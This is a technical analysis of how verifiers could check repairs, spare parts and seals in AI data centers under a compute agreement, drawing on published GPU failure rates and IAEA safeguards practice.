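Apple already combines several of these checks in a commercial service that processes AI requests from iPhones and other devices, according to its announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*. At the factory, staff list the components of each server and take high-resolution images of them. They then seal the server and activate a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data center, Apple checks it extensively again before admitting it to the service. Several Apple teams compare data from independent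 sources, and an outside observer monitors the process.

Apple then issues a certificate for keys based on a secret in the server's processor. A user's device will not send data to a server unless it can validate the certificate and the server can attest that it is running software Apple has publicly listed. A failed check therefore immediately stops user data from going to the server, without a manager having to decide that the problem is serious enough. A monitored data center could similarly let a repaired tray rejoin the network only when it holds a current certificate from the verifier.

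The system has had some outside scrutiny. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, a public audit report, on its controls over the process of preparing these servers for use. It covers May 2025 to April 2026. Arcium's *Beyond Apple’s Promises*, a blog post from a privacy technology company, notes that the design shares many features with earlier protected computing systems and uses their history as a guide to where problems could arise.

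The announcement describes the checks on new servers but not what happens to a server after a repair. It is unclear whether Apple opens faulty servers in the data center, sends them back to a factory or scraps them. The safest policy would be to revoke the certificate as soon as someone opens the case, then treat the repaired server as a new arrival, with fresh images, a new seal and a new certificate. This would be expensive if it happened every day, but a verifier that skipped it would be relying on factory images that no longer match the server.

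Apple is also protecting its customers against thieves, dishonest employees and compromised suppliers. It designs the processors, owns the servers and chooses the teams that inspect them. A verifier could copy the procedure to check an operator that might cheat, but it would have to take the images itself or get them from someone the operator does not control.

### How many units to check

Attestation is quick enough to run on every repaired tray. Detailed imaging and long test workloads may not be, in which case the verifier can check a random sample. If *N* units have had parts swapped, *d* of them contain an undeclared alteration and the verifier checks *n*, the chance of including at least one altered unit is:

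1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every unit in the sample comes from the unaltered ones, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not. For 1,000 swapped units, the results are:

| Altered units | 100 checked | 250 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
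| 10 | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating and poor at finding a single altered unit. The IAEA uses an approximation that works in the other direction, from the risk it will accept to the number of items it must check:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items a cheating operator must falsify to get the amount it wants. With 1,000 units and a 5% chance of a miss, the verifier must check 259 units if the operator needs to falsify ten, and 950 if it needs to falsify only one.

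The choice of *D* matters more than anything else in the formula. Stealing 5,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example, would take 1,250 falsified repairs. If there were 10,000 repairs, checking 24 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified repair. If an operator wanted to add just one device to steal model weights, *D* would be 1, and the verifier would have to check 9,500 repairs for the same chance of finding it. A sensible plan would probably sample repairs to detect stolen accelerators and fully inspect every tray that handles valuable weights.

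These figures assume that the check always detects an altered unit when it examines one. If it detects only half of the altered units it examines, the 65% chance in the table falls to about 40%. A larger sample would raise that chance, but examining more trays won't help if the method cannot detect a particular alteration. The verifier should draw the sample only after the repairs are finished, while the trays are still under observation.

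### When a check fails

A failed check usually has an innocent explanation. Suppose a verifier tests 1,000 repaired trays, one of which has been altered. The test catches an altered tray 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones. It will produce about ten false alarms and, most likely, one genuine detection, so a tray that fails has only about an 8% chance of being the altered one. The system would soon lose credibility if the verifier either accused the operator after every failure or ignored the failures.

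The first step should be to keep everything as it is. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to "freeze" unverified material until someone can measure it. In a data hall, the tray would stay disconnected and under seal, and the removed part would stay in the building. The technician should not try to fix the fault by reloading the firmware, since that could also remove the evidence.

Repeating a failed test is worthwhile only for some kinds of error. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which stay the same. If a badly seated probe caused the failure, a second attempt will probably succeed. If the manufacturer has moved a component in the latest version of the board, every new board will differ from the reference image no matter how often the verifier photographs it. A different method, or a call to the manufacturer, would explain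 the difference faster.

If the discrepancy remains, the verifier should look beyond the tray, because an altered spare raises doubts about other parts from the same delivery, other trays the same technicians have repaired, and anything else they could reach during the same opening. Finding one altered unit among 100 checked is also a good reason to check the other 900, because the purpose of checking is now to find out how many units were altered.

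Some cases will never have a clear answer. If the verifier followed the Air Force's rule for critical components, it would remove the tray from the monitored facility's approved equipment, even without proof of wrongdoing. The operator would lose a tray that may be good. That loss seems acceptable if it happens only occasionally, and it gives the operator a reason to keep records that resolve such cases.

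A deadline is also necessary, because an operator could otherwise keep a failed check under discussion indefinitely. The IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2026). The deadline in an agreement on AI chips could similarly be based on how long it would take to put stolen accelerators to use or send copied weights abroad. For weights, the deadline may need to fall before the tray reconnects to a network.

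The IAEA's glossary also describes near-real-time systems that compare the operator's declarations with data from the agency's instruments. If the two match, the system can signal the operator to proceed with a step that is often irreversible, such as welding a canister of spent fuel before long-term storage. In a data hall, such a signal is most needed before the tray returns to service and before the old part leaves the building.

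### What happens to the removed part

The removed part is easy to neglect, because everyone's attention is on getting the tray running again. The basic control is a stock balance:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = 0

If the failed-parts store starts the month with 40 accelerators, receives 25 and sends out 30, it should end with 35. In nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, the measured amount rarely matches the expected amount exactly because of measurement error, and a thief may hope to take little enough that the loss passes as error. Accelerators are counted in whole units, so even a difference of one needs an explanation.

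Parts can be missing even when the balance is zero. The IAEA glossary describes several ways to conceal a loss, and most of them would work with computer parts. Operators can adjust a nuclear balance with unverified entries for discards and waste. The equivalent in a data center would be an unverified record that three accelerators were shredded. Someone can also replace a real item with a dummy, which leaves the count correct, so the inspector has to open the box to detect the swap. Material can also disappear between two sites, so the IAEA matches shipments with receipts and sends states a statement of the results twice a year. A verifier could likewise match returned accelerators with the manufacturer's receipts, preferably within days.

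The verifier should also test whether a "failed" part has really failed. Some faults appear only under heavy load or at high temperature, so an honestly removed accelerator may work perfectly on a test bench, and one working part is weak evidence of cheating. It would be stronger evidence if half of one operator's returned accelerators worked when the usual figure was a tenth. Someone could also repair a faulty accelerator or run it at reduced capacity, so the verifier should count it as working until somebody destroys it or the manufacturer confirms its return.

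Removed parts may also contain secrets. When the Air Force takes a certified component out of operational use, staff remove its codes and other classified material before two-person control ends. If there is no procedure for removing the codes from a code device, control continues until all of them are obsolete or the authority in charge of them has given other instructions. Staff should likewise remove the data from a compute tray before the tray leaves the observer's sight.

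An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, but its firmware chips and the tray's drives keep theirs. A working drive can usually be erased with a built-in command. If everything on it is encrypted, destroying the key has the same effect and takes seconds. A broken drive may not respond to any command and may have to be shredded. Erasing a part can remove traces of altered firmware that the verifier needs, along with the operator's secrets. The observer should therefore have the firmware's hash recorded before anyone wipes the part, and keep the part intact if the tray has failed a check.

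Manufacturers often want faulty parts back to honor a warranty or find out what went wrong. In that case, the operator can seal the erased accelerators in a numbered crate with the observer present, and the manufacturer can confirm the seal and serial numbers on arrival. If the manufacturer will not take part, or the operator does not trust it with the hardware, it is simpler to destroy the parts on site. The observer should check each part's serial number immediately before it goes into the shredder and watch the pieces come out.

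Manufacturers repair some returned accelerators and send them out again as replacements, so a facility may also get back a part it sent away, perhaps with new components and different firmware under the old serial number. The verifier's records would show that the part had passed every check before it failed. But it has since spent weeks unobserved, so it should enter the spares store as a new part, with no credit for its earlier inspections.

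## How often AI servers need physical repair

These checks take time whenever a technician opens a rack, so the total time they add depends on how often racks need opening. Companies that train large AI models have published a fair amount about failures, but they mostly count interruptions to training, because one fault can idle thousands of accelerators. A verifier needs to know how often a technician has to touch the equipment. Operators rarely publish this hands-on intervention rate, so outsiders have to estimate it from the interruptions.

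### From failures to visits

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the combined running time of all the accelerators. Its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF). A whole cluster's MTBF gets shorter as the cluster grows, because it has more parts that can fail.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which it described in 2024, is the usual reference point. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. That is one every 3.1 hours on average. Multiplying this interval by 16,384 gives about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years, between interruptions for each accelerator, which is equivalent to 173 interruptions per 1,000 accelerators per year.

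An interruption is not yet a visit by a technician. The conversion is:

visits = interruptions × share needing hands × visits per repair + repairs of faults that did not stop training + planned visits

### Failure rates in recent clusters

Meta has since reported a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 105 per 1,000 accelerators per year. The paper also reports that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 290 per 1,000 accelerators per year. The two rates would match if failures grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. A larger cluster needs more layers of network equipment, which may explain part of the gap.

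Lablup's own data come from 63 servers with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators. They had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 224 per 1,000 accelerators per year. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 130 and 360.

Recently introduced hardware can be much less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that Microsoft averaged 5.52 disruptions a day when it first deployed a cluster of more than 1,600 accelerators of a new type, or roughly 1,200 disruptions per 1,000 accelerators per year.

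Estimates of how often AI servers need repair depend heavily on what people count. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. It reports 63,253 errors on the 848 GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere generation.

| Cluster | Accelerators | What was counted | Per 1,000 accelerators per year |
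|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 173 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 105 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 224 |
| SIGMA, at first | over 1,600 | 5.52 disruptions per day | about 1,200 |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 | 63,253 errors in 855 days | about 31,800 |

More than half of the errors were a single type of memory error, and one faulty GPU produced 99% of those, so the last figure does not mean that technicians repaired each GPU 32 times a year. Cui and colleagues found that at most ten GPUs had the other serious memory errors that would probably lead staff to replace them.

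Network faults are even easier to misread, because many are link flaps, in which a connection drops and usually recovers within seconds. *Varuna* (2026) reports 5,000 to 60,000 flaps a day in an Alibaba cluster with 15,000 GPUs, but only 0.057% of links fail each month. If each accelerator has one link to the network, this works out to at least 120,000 flaps per 1,000 accelerators per year, but only about seven lasting failures. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), which covers four AI training clusters, describes fixing flaps as a very low priority because the network can usually route around them.

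### Faults that nobody has to touch

Many failures need only a restart. On Lablup's cluster, the most common fault was an error in NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and the prescribed response is to reset the GPU remotely. A GPU that drops off its server's internal connection requires a reboot, while a contained memory error requires only restarting the job. The first response to at least ten of the 17 failures was a remote fix, although some may have needed a technician later.

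ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published similar evidence from 19 training jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Retrying resolved 23% of failures, reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9%, and removing machines that automatic checks had flagged resolved 33% (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). A removed machine may not be broken, because when the cause is unclear, ByteDance removes a whole group of suspect machines so that training can continue. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing found defects in two.

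The data from Salpekar and colleagues give an upper limit on the share of interruptions that need physical repair. Of 678 interruptions, 406 (60%) fall into categories that name a physical component. Some of these would not need a technician, since a firmware bug caused an increasing number of the drive failures. The remaining categories include 37 cases of corrupted calculations, which investigators traced to seven servers, so they would have led to about seven repairs.

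The SIGMA team increased the share of hardware failures that its software handled without human help from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. The software handled these failures by moving the job to healthy machines, so somebody still had to repair the faulty hardware.

### Which repairs open the chassis

A technician who replaces a cable may need to open only the rack, whereas replacing an accelerator exposes the inside of the server. The component faults in Meta's data can be sorted by where the parts normally sit:

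| Part | Interruptions | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their built-in memory | 214 | Inside the server |
| Devices on the server's internal connections, including GPUs | 122 | Inside the server |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | Inside, though some slide out at the front |
| Main memory | 2 | Inside the server |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | Outside the server |
| Cooling | 2 | Inside or outside |

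About 90% of these faults were in parts inside the server, but the mix varies between clusters. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 training failures, also found that hardware was the leading cause, but the faulty hardware was most often the network. Lablup cites figures from an earlier ByteDance system in which 5.7% of failures occurred because a server no longer recognized its internal network card, and only 0.9% because of faulty optical cables, which plug in from outside.

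Interruption counts also leave out many repairs outside the server, because operators install spare capacity there. Servers usually have more power supplies than they need, so training continues when one fails, but somebody eventually has to replace it. In NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack system, the power supplies are in shelves separate from the compute trays, and NVIDIA lists them among the parts that customers can replace themselves.

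Optical links are probably the largest group of these hidden repairs. About 0.004% of the optical links in a typical cluster of Google's TPUv4 accelerators fail each day, according to a report in the trade publication Converge Digest on a talk by Google's Ryohei Urata. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a TPUv4 supercomputer with 4,096 accelerators and 6,144 such links. These figures imply about 22 link failures per 1,000 accelerators per year, three times the Alibaba figure. Technicians may fix some of these failures by cleaning or reseating a connector, and others by replacing the optical module or cable.

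Cooling repairs depend on the server's design. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trains models on tens of thousands of air-cooled AMD accelerators. Technicians can often replace the fans in such servers without removing the cover. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, plus nine switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). In a liquid-cooled tray, metal plates carry coolant over the chips, and hoses connect the tray to pipes in the rack. The pumps and filters are usually elsewhere, so a leak can require work inside the tray, at the back of the rack or outside the rack.

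### Why one fault can take several visits

In Google's repair process, one fault can lead to technicians opening the same machine several times. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes AI machines with more than 100 replaceable parts each. After a failure, software takes the machine out of service and runs tests that last many hours. A diagnostic system then suggests a repair, a technician carries it out, and the machine is tested again. If it fails, the cycle repeats, and after a set number of attempts an expert takes over.

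Many faults can be fixed by reseating a part once, which means unplugging it and plugging it back in. Reseating an accelerator involves opening the tray just as fully as replacing it does, but leaves the list of serial numbers unchanged. A verifier relying on a repair log that recorded only replacements would therefore miss many of the openings.

Better diagnosis should reduce repeat visits. Google's new system identifies faulty components more accurately than its hand-written rules did, and has reduced downtime by 18% for GPU machines and 16% for Google's own accelerators. Repairs can also cause new faults, which Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft give as one reason to develop repair robots.

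Failures also tend to recur in the same machines. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that finding and removing the worst ones, which Meta engineers call "lemon nodes", cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a Chinese language model, reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Repeated openings of one rack are therefore normal, and a verifier could not treat them alone as suspicious.

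A faulty machine is often out of service for much longer than a technician spends working on it. At Microsoft, repairs of early-life accelerators often took several days, mainly because of the schedules of outside service teams. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes three to five days for hardware recovery in its simulations and suggests that this may be too short for parts in high demand. On the Illinois system, it could take up to 48 hours to let current jobs finish, maintain the server and reboot it. Operators seldom publish how many technicians they employ at a site, so hands-on time is hard to estimate from staffing.

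### The first months, and planned work

*AIReSim* (2026) explains that hardware failures typically follow a "bathtub curve". They are common at first, as defects from manufacture and installation appear, then fall to a steady level and rise again as parts wear out. At Illinois, most serious memory errors occurred during the testing phase. The SIGMA team found that many jobs failed within their first 5 to 20 minutes, a sign that some machines were already faulty. As the team screened out bad machines and improved its software, the longest time a large job ran before failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July.

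The first months are therefore a bad time to begin sealed operation. If the verifier records its baseline on delivery day, it will have to update that baseline constantly. Waiting until the machines have passed their acceptance tests avoids much of this work, but by then the operator's technicians will have had weeks of unobserved access. A compromise would be to count and identify the accelerators on delivery, then complete the detailed baseline after testing.

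Planned work continues after failures become less frequent. Most firmware updates arrive over the network, but a technician has to visit if an update leaves a machine unresponsive or requires a cable connected directly to the board. Technicians also clean optical connectors and, in air-cooled halls, replace dust filters. In liquid-cooled systems, they test the coolant, replace filters and occasionally top up the coolant, though much of this work happens at equipment outside the racks. When a data center expands, technicians have to connect the new racks to existing switches, which may be inside a sealed space.

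Replacing a whole generation of accelerators is a separate job from repair. At 72 accelerators to a rack, 1,000 accelerators fill about 14 racks. An operator that replaces them every five years moves 14 racks out and 14 in, an average of fewer than six rack movements a year. These replacements are large operations but easy to schedule, and the verifier needs a new baseline for the new racks anyway.

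### Estimated visits per 1,000 accelerators

The estimates below cover a cluster after its first months and exclude work to expand it or replace its hardware with a newer generation. A visit is one occasion when a technician touches the equipment, so a second attempt at the same repair counts as another visit.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per year | 105 | 175 | 290 |
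| Share needing hands | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Visits per repair | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Visits after interruptions** | 25 | 105 | 350 |
| Visits for links, power supplies and other faults that did not stop training | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Planned visits | 14 | 42 | 83 |
| **Total visits per year** | **about 50** | **about 170** | **about 500** |

The low and high interruption rates come from Salpekar and colleagues, and the middle rate is close to the one for Llama 3. The high share, 60%, is the upper limit from Meta's list of causes. The middle share, 40%, is somewhat above the third of failures that ByteDance resolved by removing flagged machines, and the low share is a judgment. For faults that did not stop training, the low and middle figures are based on the Alibaba and Google link data, plus a few other repairs. The high figure allows for the many additional links between switches. The figures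 for planned visits are based on technicians working on each of the 14 racks once, three times or six times a year.

In the middle case, if faults are distributed as in Meta's data, technicians would open a server on about 95 of the 170 visits and only the rack on most of the others. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 visits a day.

Other data suggest that the range is reasonable. The low case has 21 repairs per 1,000 accelerators per year before counting repeat visits. At Illinois, there were 31 errors in which a GPU dropped off its internal connections, and ten GPUs had serious memory errors. If each of those 31 errors and each of those ten GPUs had led to a repair, the rate would also have been about 21. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% per month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers with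 eight GPUs, they imply 30 to 75 failures per 1,000 accelerators per year, compared with 70 repairs in the middle case.

A bad batch of hardware could exceed even the high case. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted only about 2.8 years on average, or roughly 300 failures per 1,000 GPUs per year, whereas the high case assumes about 175 repairs. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a sevenfold variation in the failure rate over time within one cluster of 16,000 Nvidia A100 accelerators.

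The weakest inputs are visits per repair and planned visits, both guesses. Raising visits per repair from 1.5 to 2.5 in the middle case would add 70 visits a year. The low and high cases each combine several assumptions that all shift the estimate in the same direction, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

Operators could replace most of these assumptions with counts from their own records. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026), for example, uses repair tickets and inspection reports on returned parts from a network with several million optical modules. A verifier should ask for a year of such records before agreeing to a maintenance procedure. It should also compare them with the manufacturer's records of returned parts, because an operator planning to cheat would benefit from exaggerating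 how often its machines break.

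## Whether the procedures can keep pace with routine servicing

Procedures designed for equipment that mostly stays shut may not cope with about 47 visits a day, the middle estimate for a site with 100,000 accelerators. A pessimist could give five reasons to expect them to fail:

- Technicians open the equipment often.
- Each opening requires trusted people at the time and a check afterwards.
- Such people are scarce.
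- Unchecked changes accumulate.
- One undeclared change may be enough to defeat the agreement.

If all five claims are true, the verifier must either delay repairs or gradually lose track of what is in the building. However, the claims about people and accumulation are weaker than they look, and how much a single change matters depends on what the agreement prohibits.

### Staffing one large site

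At a site with 100,000 accelerators, if 9% needed a hands-on repair each year, technicians would open servers 9,000 times a year, or about 25 times a day. That rate is close to the middle estimate for such visits, about 95 per 1,000 accelerators. Each opening might occupy one of the verifier's observers for two hours, which is about the time covered by the invented log entry for rack B07, from issuing the new seal at 09:45 to destroying the old one at 11:40. The observers would work a total of about 50 hours a day, or 2,300 eight-hour shifts a year.

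This is a lot by nuclear standards. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022, reports 14,066 days in the field worldwide that year, with 1,353 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards. One data center would therefore need about 16% as many inspector-days as all the world's nuclear safeguards, and more than 200 times the roughly ten days that the average nuclear location received.

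The agency's workload has changed little since. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications, about as many as in 2022, and checked more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). With one seal per opening, the data center alone would add 9,000 seal checks a year.

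The number of observers needed depends heavily on the repair rate. The table applies the same two hours per visit to the estimates for a site of this size. Its last column shows how many pieces of equipment would be waiting for the verifier's approval at any time if approval took two days.

| Repair rate | Visits per year | Visits per day | Observer-days per year | Compared with IAEA field days in 2022 | Awaiting approval |
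|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 5,000 | 14 | 1,300 | 9% | 27 |
| 9% example | 9,000 | 25 | 2,300 | 16% | 50 |
| Middle estimate | 17,000 | 47 | 4,300 | 30% | 93 |
| High estimate | 50,000 | 137 | 12,500 | 89% | 274 |

The low, middle and high rows count every visit, including cable replacements that may take only minutes, so two hours is often too long. If observers attended only the visits where a technician opens a server, the middle estimate would fall to about 2,400 observer-days, close to the 9% example.

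Staffing for the average workload would also leave technicians waiting, because faults arrive unevenly. Fifty hours of work a day would occupy just over two observers around the clock. If faults arrive at random and repair times vary widely, technicians would wait about an hour on average with three observers on duty and about 12 minutes with four. Keeping four on duty day and night takes about 20 full-time employees.

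A site could manage with fewer people by leaving non-urgent repairs for the day shift. This would often add little downtime, because faulty machines can already be out of service for days while operators test them or wait for a vendor. Even without deferring repairs, 20 people is a small staff for a site with 100,000 accelerators. The comparison with the IAEA makes the task look harder than it is, since the agency's total reflects the inspections that governments have agreed to and paid for, and more money could allow more inspections.

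### Whether enough people are available

Pay may make it hard to recruit inspectors. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the frontier of AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years.

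That comparison applies mostly to inspectors who evaluate AI models. An observer at a repair needs roughly the skills of a data center technician. Every repair already has a technician, so adding an observer would at most double the hours of labor, and the industry must already employ a large share of the skilled people required. Independence from the operator is harder to secure, because a technician who hopes to work for the operator next year may not want to report a violation.

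Pay would not be a large expense either. Twenty observers at $130,000 each would cost $2.6 million a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100 accelerators at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost around $3.1 billion. The observers' annual pay would be less than 0.1% of that. Travel, housing and training might double or triple the cost of the observers, but it would still be small by comparison.

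A worldwide agreement would need far more people. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and today's number is probably higher. At the 9% rate, technicians would open equipment 1.8 million times a year. Watching them would take about 450,000 observer-days, 32 times the IAEA's total for 2022. That is full-time work for about 2,100 people, not counting waits, travel or night shifts. By comparison, the IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors had 12 participants in 2022.

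Governments could probably train a few thousand technicians if they considered the agreement important, but not in its first few months. The training would also need regular updates, because an observer who can spot an extra part in one compute tray might miss one in the next model. AMC Insights notes that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work.

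Staffing needs could also double if each side insists on its own safeguards against espionage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that an operator may want teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Two observers at each repair would raise the total in the example to about 4,500 observer-days a year. A small inspectorate would have trouble staffing this, though the expense would still be minor for the owner of billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

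### Whether an observer must attend every repair

Sending observers to a random fifth of repairs would save the verifier labor, but a dishonest technician would see when no observer was present and cheat then. As with the sampling of repaired trays, the operator must not know the selection in advance.

Cankaya's working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, applies this principle to the data that AI servers send and receive. Monitoring devices called network taps copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it. The operator keeps the data, while the verifier keeps only the hashes. The verifier later selects random samples, and the operator must produce data that match the hashes.

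The verifier could choose among video recordings of repairs in the same way, as long as the tray and the removed part stayed under seal until it had chosen. For a cable replacement outside the servers, the recording and seals might be enough without an observer. When a technician opens a server, the verifier would want an observer present, because the technician's hands and body can block the camera.

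Fewer observers would also mean fewer people who could copy the operator's secrets. Cankaya recommends eliminating manual inspection wherever possible, partly for this reason, but also assumes that somebody continuously monitors who enters the data center and which devices they interact with during maintenance. Automation can therefore reduce skilled inspection much more than it reduces the need to watch technicians.

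### How much equipment remains unverified

An opening creates an assurance gap that lasts until the verifier clears the equipment, meaning that it confirms that the only change from the baseline is the declared one. Little's law, a result from queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, gives the average size of the gap:

units awaiting clearance = openings per day × days from opening to clearance

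The average number of unverified trays is the number opened per day multiplied by the days each takes to clear. This holds whether faults arrive evenly or in clusters, as long as the backlog does not keep growing. If 25 trays are opened a day and each takes two days to clear, 50 are unverified on average. At four accelerators per tray, that is 200 accelerators, or 0.2% of the site.

Unchecked changes accumulate only if trays are opened faster than the verifier can clear them. If 25 trays are opened each day and the verifier clears 25, the backlog stays at about 50 however many years the site operates. If the verifier can clear only 24, the backlog grows by one tray a day, or 365 in the first year. The verifier also needs some spare capacity to recover from busy weeks. The pessimist's argument therefore holds only if the inspectorate is understaffed.

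This reply assumes that the checks work. An alteration that passes every test stays in the tray after clearance, and such alterations can accumulate even without a backlog. The verifier could look for them by examining random trays that nobody has recently repaired, but at 30 trays a day, reaching any particular tray among the site's 25,000 would take more than two years on average.

Two days should be enough for most trays. Attestation and photographs take minutes, and test workloads usually take less than a few hours. Cankaya estimates that filling all the volatile memory in a group of racks with random data, to verify that nothing else remains there, takes tens of minutes. Doing the same with the drives takes hours. Most of the two days would therefore go to waiting for a reviewer, an answer from the manufacturer or a second opinion.

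A few disputed trays can make the gap much larger. Suppose the verifier clears 95% of trays in two days, but the other 5% take 60 days because the two sides disagree about a failed test. The average clearance time rises to 4.9 days and the gap to about 120 trays, 75 of them in dispute. Hiring more observers would do little to fix this, while better tests and a quick way to settle disagreements would help more. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive ways to investigate.

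### Keeping unverified trays out of service

Whether 200 unverified accelerators are a serious problem depends partly on whether they are running. The draft agreement prohibits clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. It also requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans new runs above 10^24. If each of the 200 accelerators sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, together they would reach 10^22 operations in about a day and a half and 10^24 in less than five months.

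An operator would have trouble using the unverified trays for a secret training run, because they would be scattered across the site and change every few days. But even 0.2% of a large site is a lot of computing power. Keeping repaired trays off the network until they are cleared, as Apple does with new servers, would prevent their use. At the draft agreement's price, this would leave about $6 million worth of accelerators idle at any time, a small cost for a site worth billions. It would also give the operator a reason to help the verifier finish quickly.

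Disconnecting a tray does not help if a technician copied model weights while the tray was open. Disconnection also becomes impractical if each repair puts a much larger group of equipment in doubt.

### Which seal the repair breaks

In the example so far, only the opened tray loses its verified status, which requires evidence that the technician did not touch the others. If the whole rack shares one seal and nobody watched closely enough to confirm this, the verifier has to treat everything in the rack as unverified.

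MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a metal enclosure around eight racks of Nvidia Blackwell accelerators to block hidden radio signals. The enclosure needs doors for maintenance. MIRI notes that smaller enclosures would limit how much equipment can communicate internally without monitoring, but would cost more. Smaller enclosures would also limit how much equipment each repair puts in doubt.

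If faults occur at random, the share of enclosures in which every repair has been cleared is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the number of openings per enclosure per day and *t* is the clearance time in days. The table compares different enclosures for the same 100,000 accelerators, assuming 72 accelerators to a rack, 25 openings a day and two days to clearance.

| What each opening puts in doubt | Accelerators inside | Average number unverified | Share of site |
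|---|---|---|---|
| One tray | 4 | 200 | 0.2% |
| One rack | 72 | 3,500 | 3.5% |
| Eight racks | 576 | 25,000 | 25% |
| One of ten halls | 10,000 | 99,300 | 99.3% |
| A single hall for the whole site | 100,000 | 100,000 | practically 100% |

Every row has the same site, faults and observers, but the average gap ranges from 200 accelerators to all 100,000. With a single hall, the next repair almost always begins long before the verifier has cleared the previous one. Even if the verifier cleared every repair the moment it ended, two-hour repairs alone would leave the hall open about seven eighths of the time.

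Adding staff cannot make up for putting seals in the wrong place. Clearing trays in one day instead of two would halve the gap for sealed trays and nearly halve it for racks, but would make almost no difference to the single hall. Sealing trays instead of racks would reduce the gap by a factor of about 18. To match that with rack seals, the verifier would have to clear each repair in under three hours.

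A tray seal helps only if it stops the technician from reaching the tray's contents, including from behind. The observer would also need to check the seals on neighboring trays before and after the repair. These checks are still much less work than testing all 18 compute trays in a rack.

Guards and cameras at the hall door can count the accelerators that enter and leave, even though a seal on the door would rarely be intact. The best arrangement is probably to seal the trays and search people at the door, because a seal on a busy door would be broken so often for authorized entry that it would provide very little assurance.

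### Why a small gap can hide a chosen tray

An operator's chance of getting at a particular tray can be much higher than the average gap of 0.2%. The operator can file a false fault report and have the tray opened the same day, or it can wait for a real fault. If 9,000 repairs a year were spread randomly over 25,000 trays, about 30% of trays would be opened at least once in a year, and more than 80% within five years.

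The timing also favors the operator. Two days is little time to assemble a stolen cluster, but someone copying data may finish before the two-day wait starts. Close observation during the repair might prevent this, but faster clearance would not.

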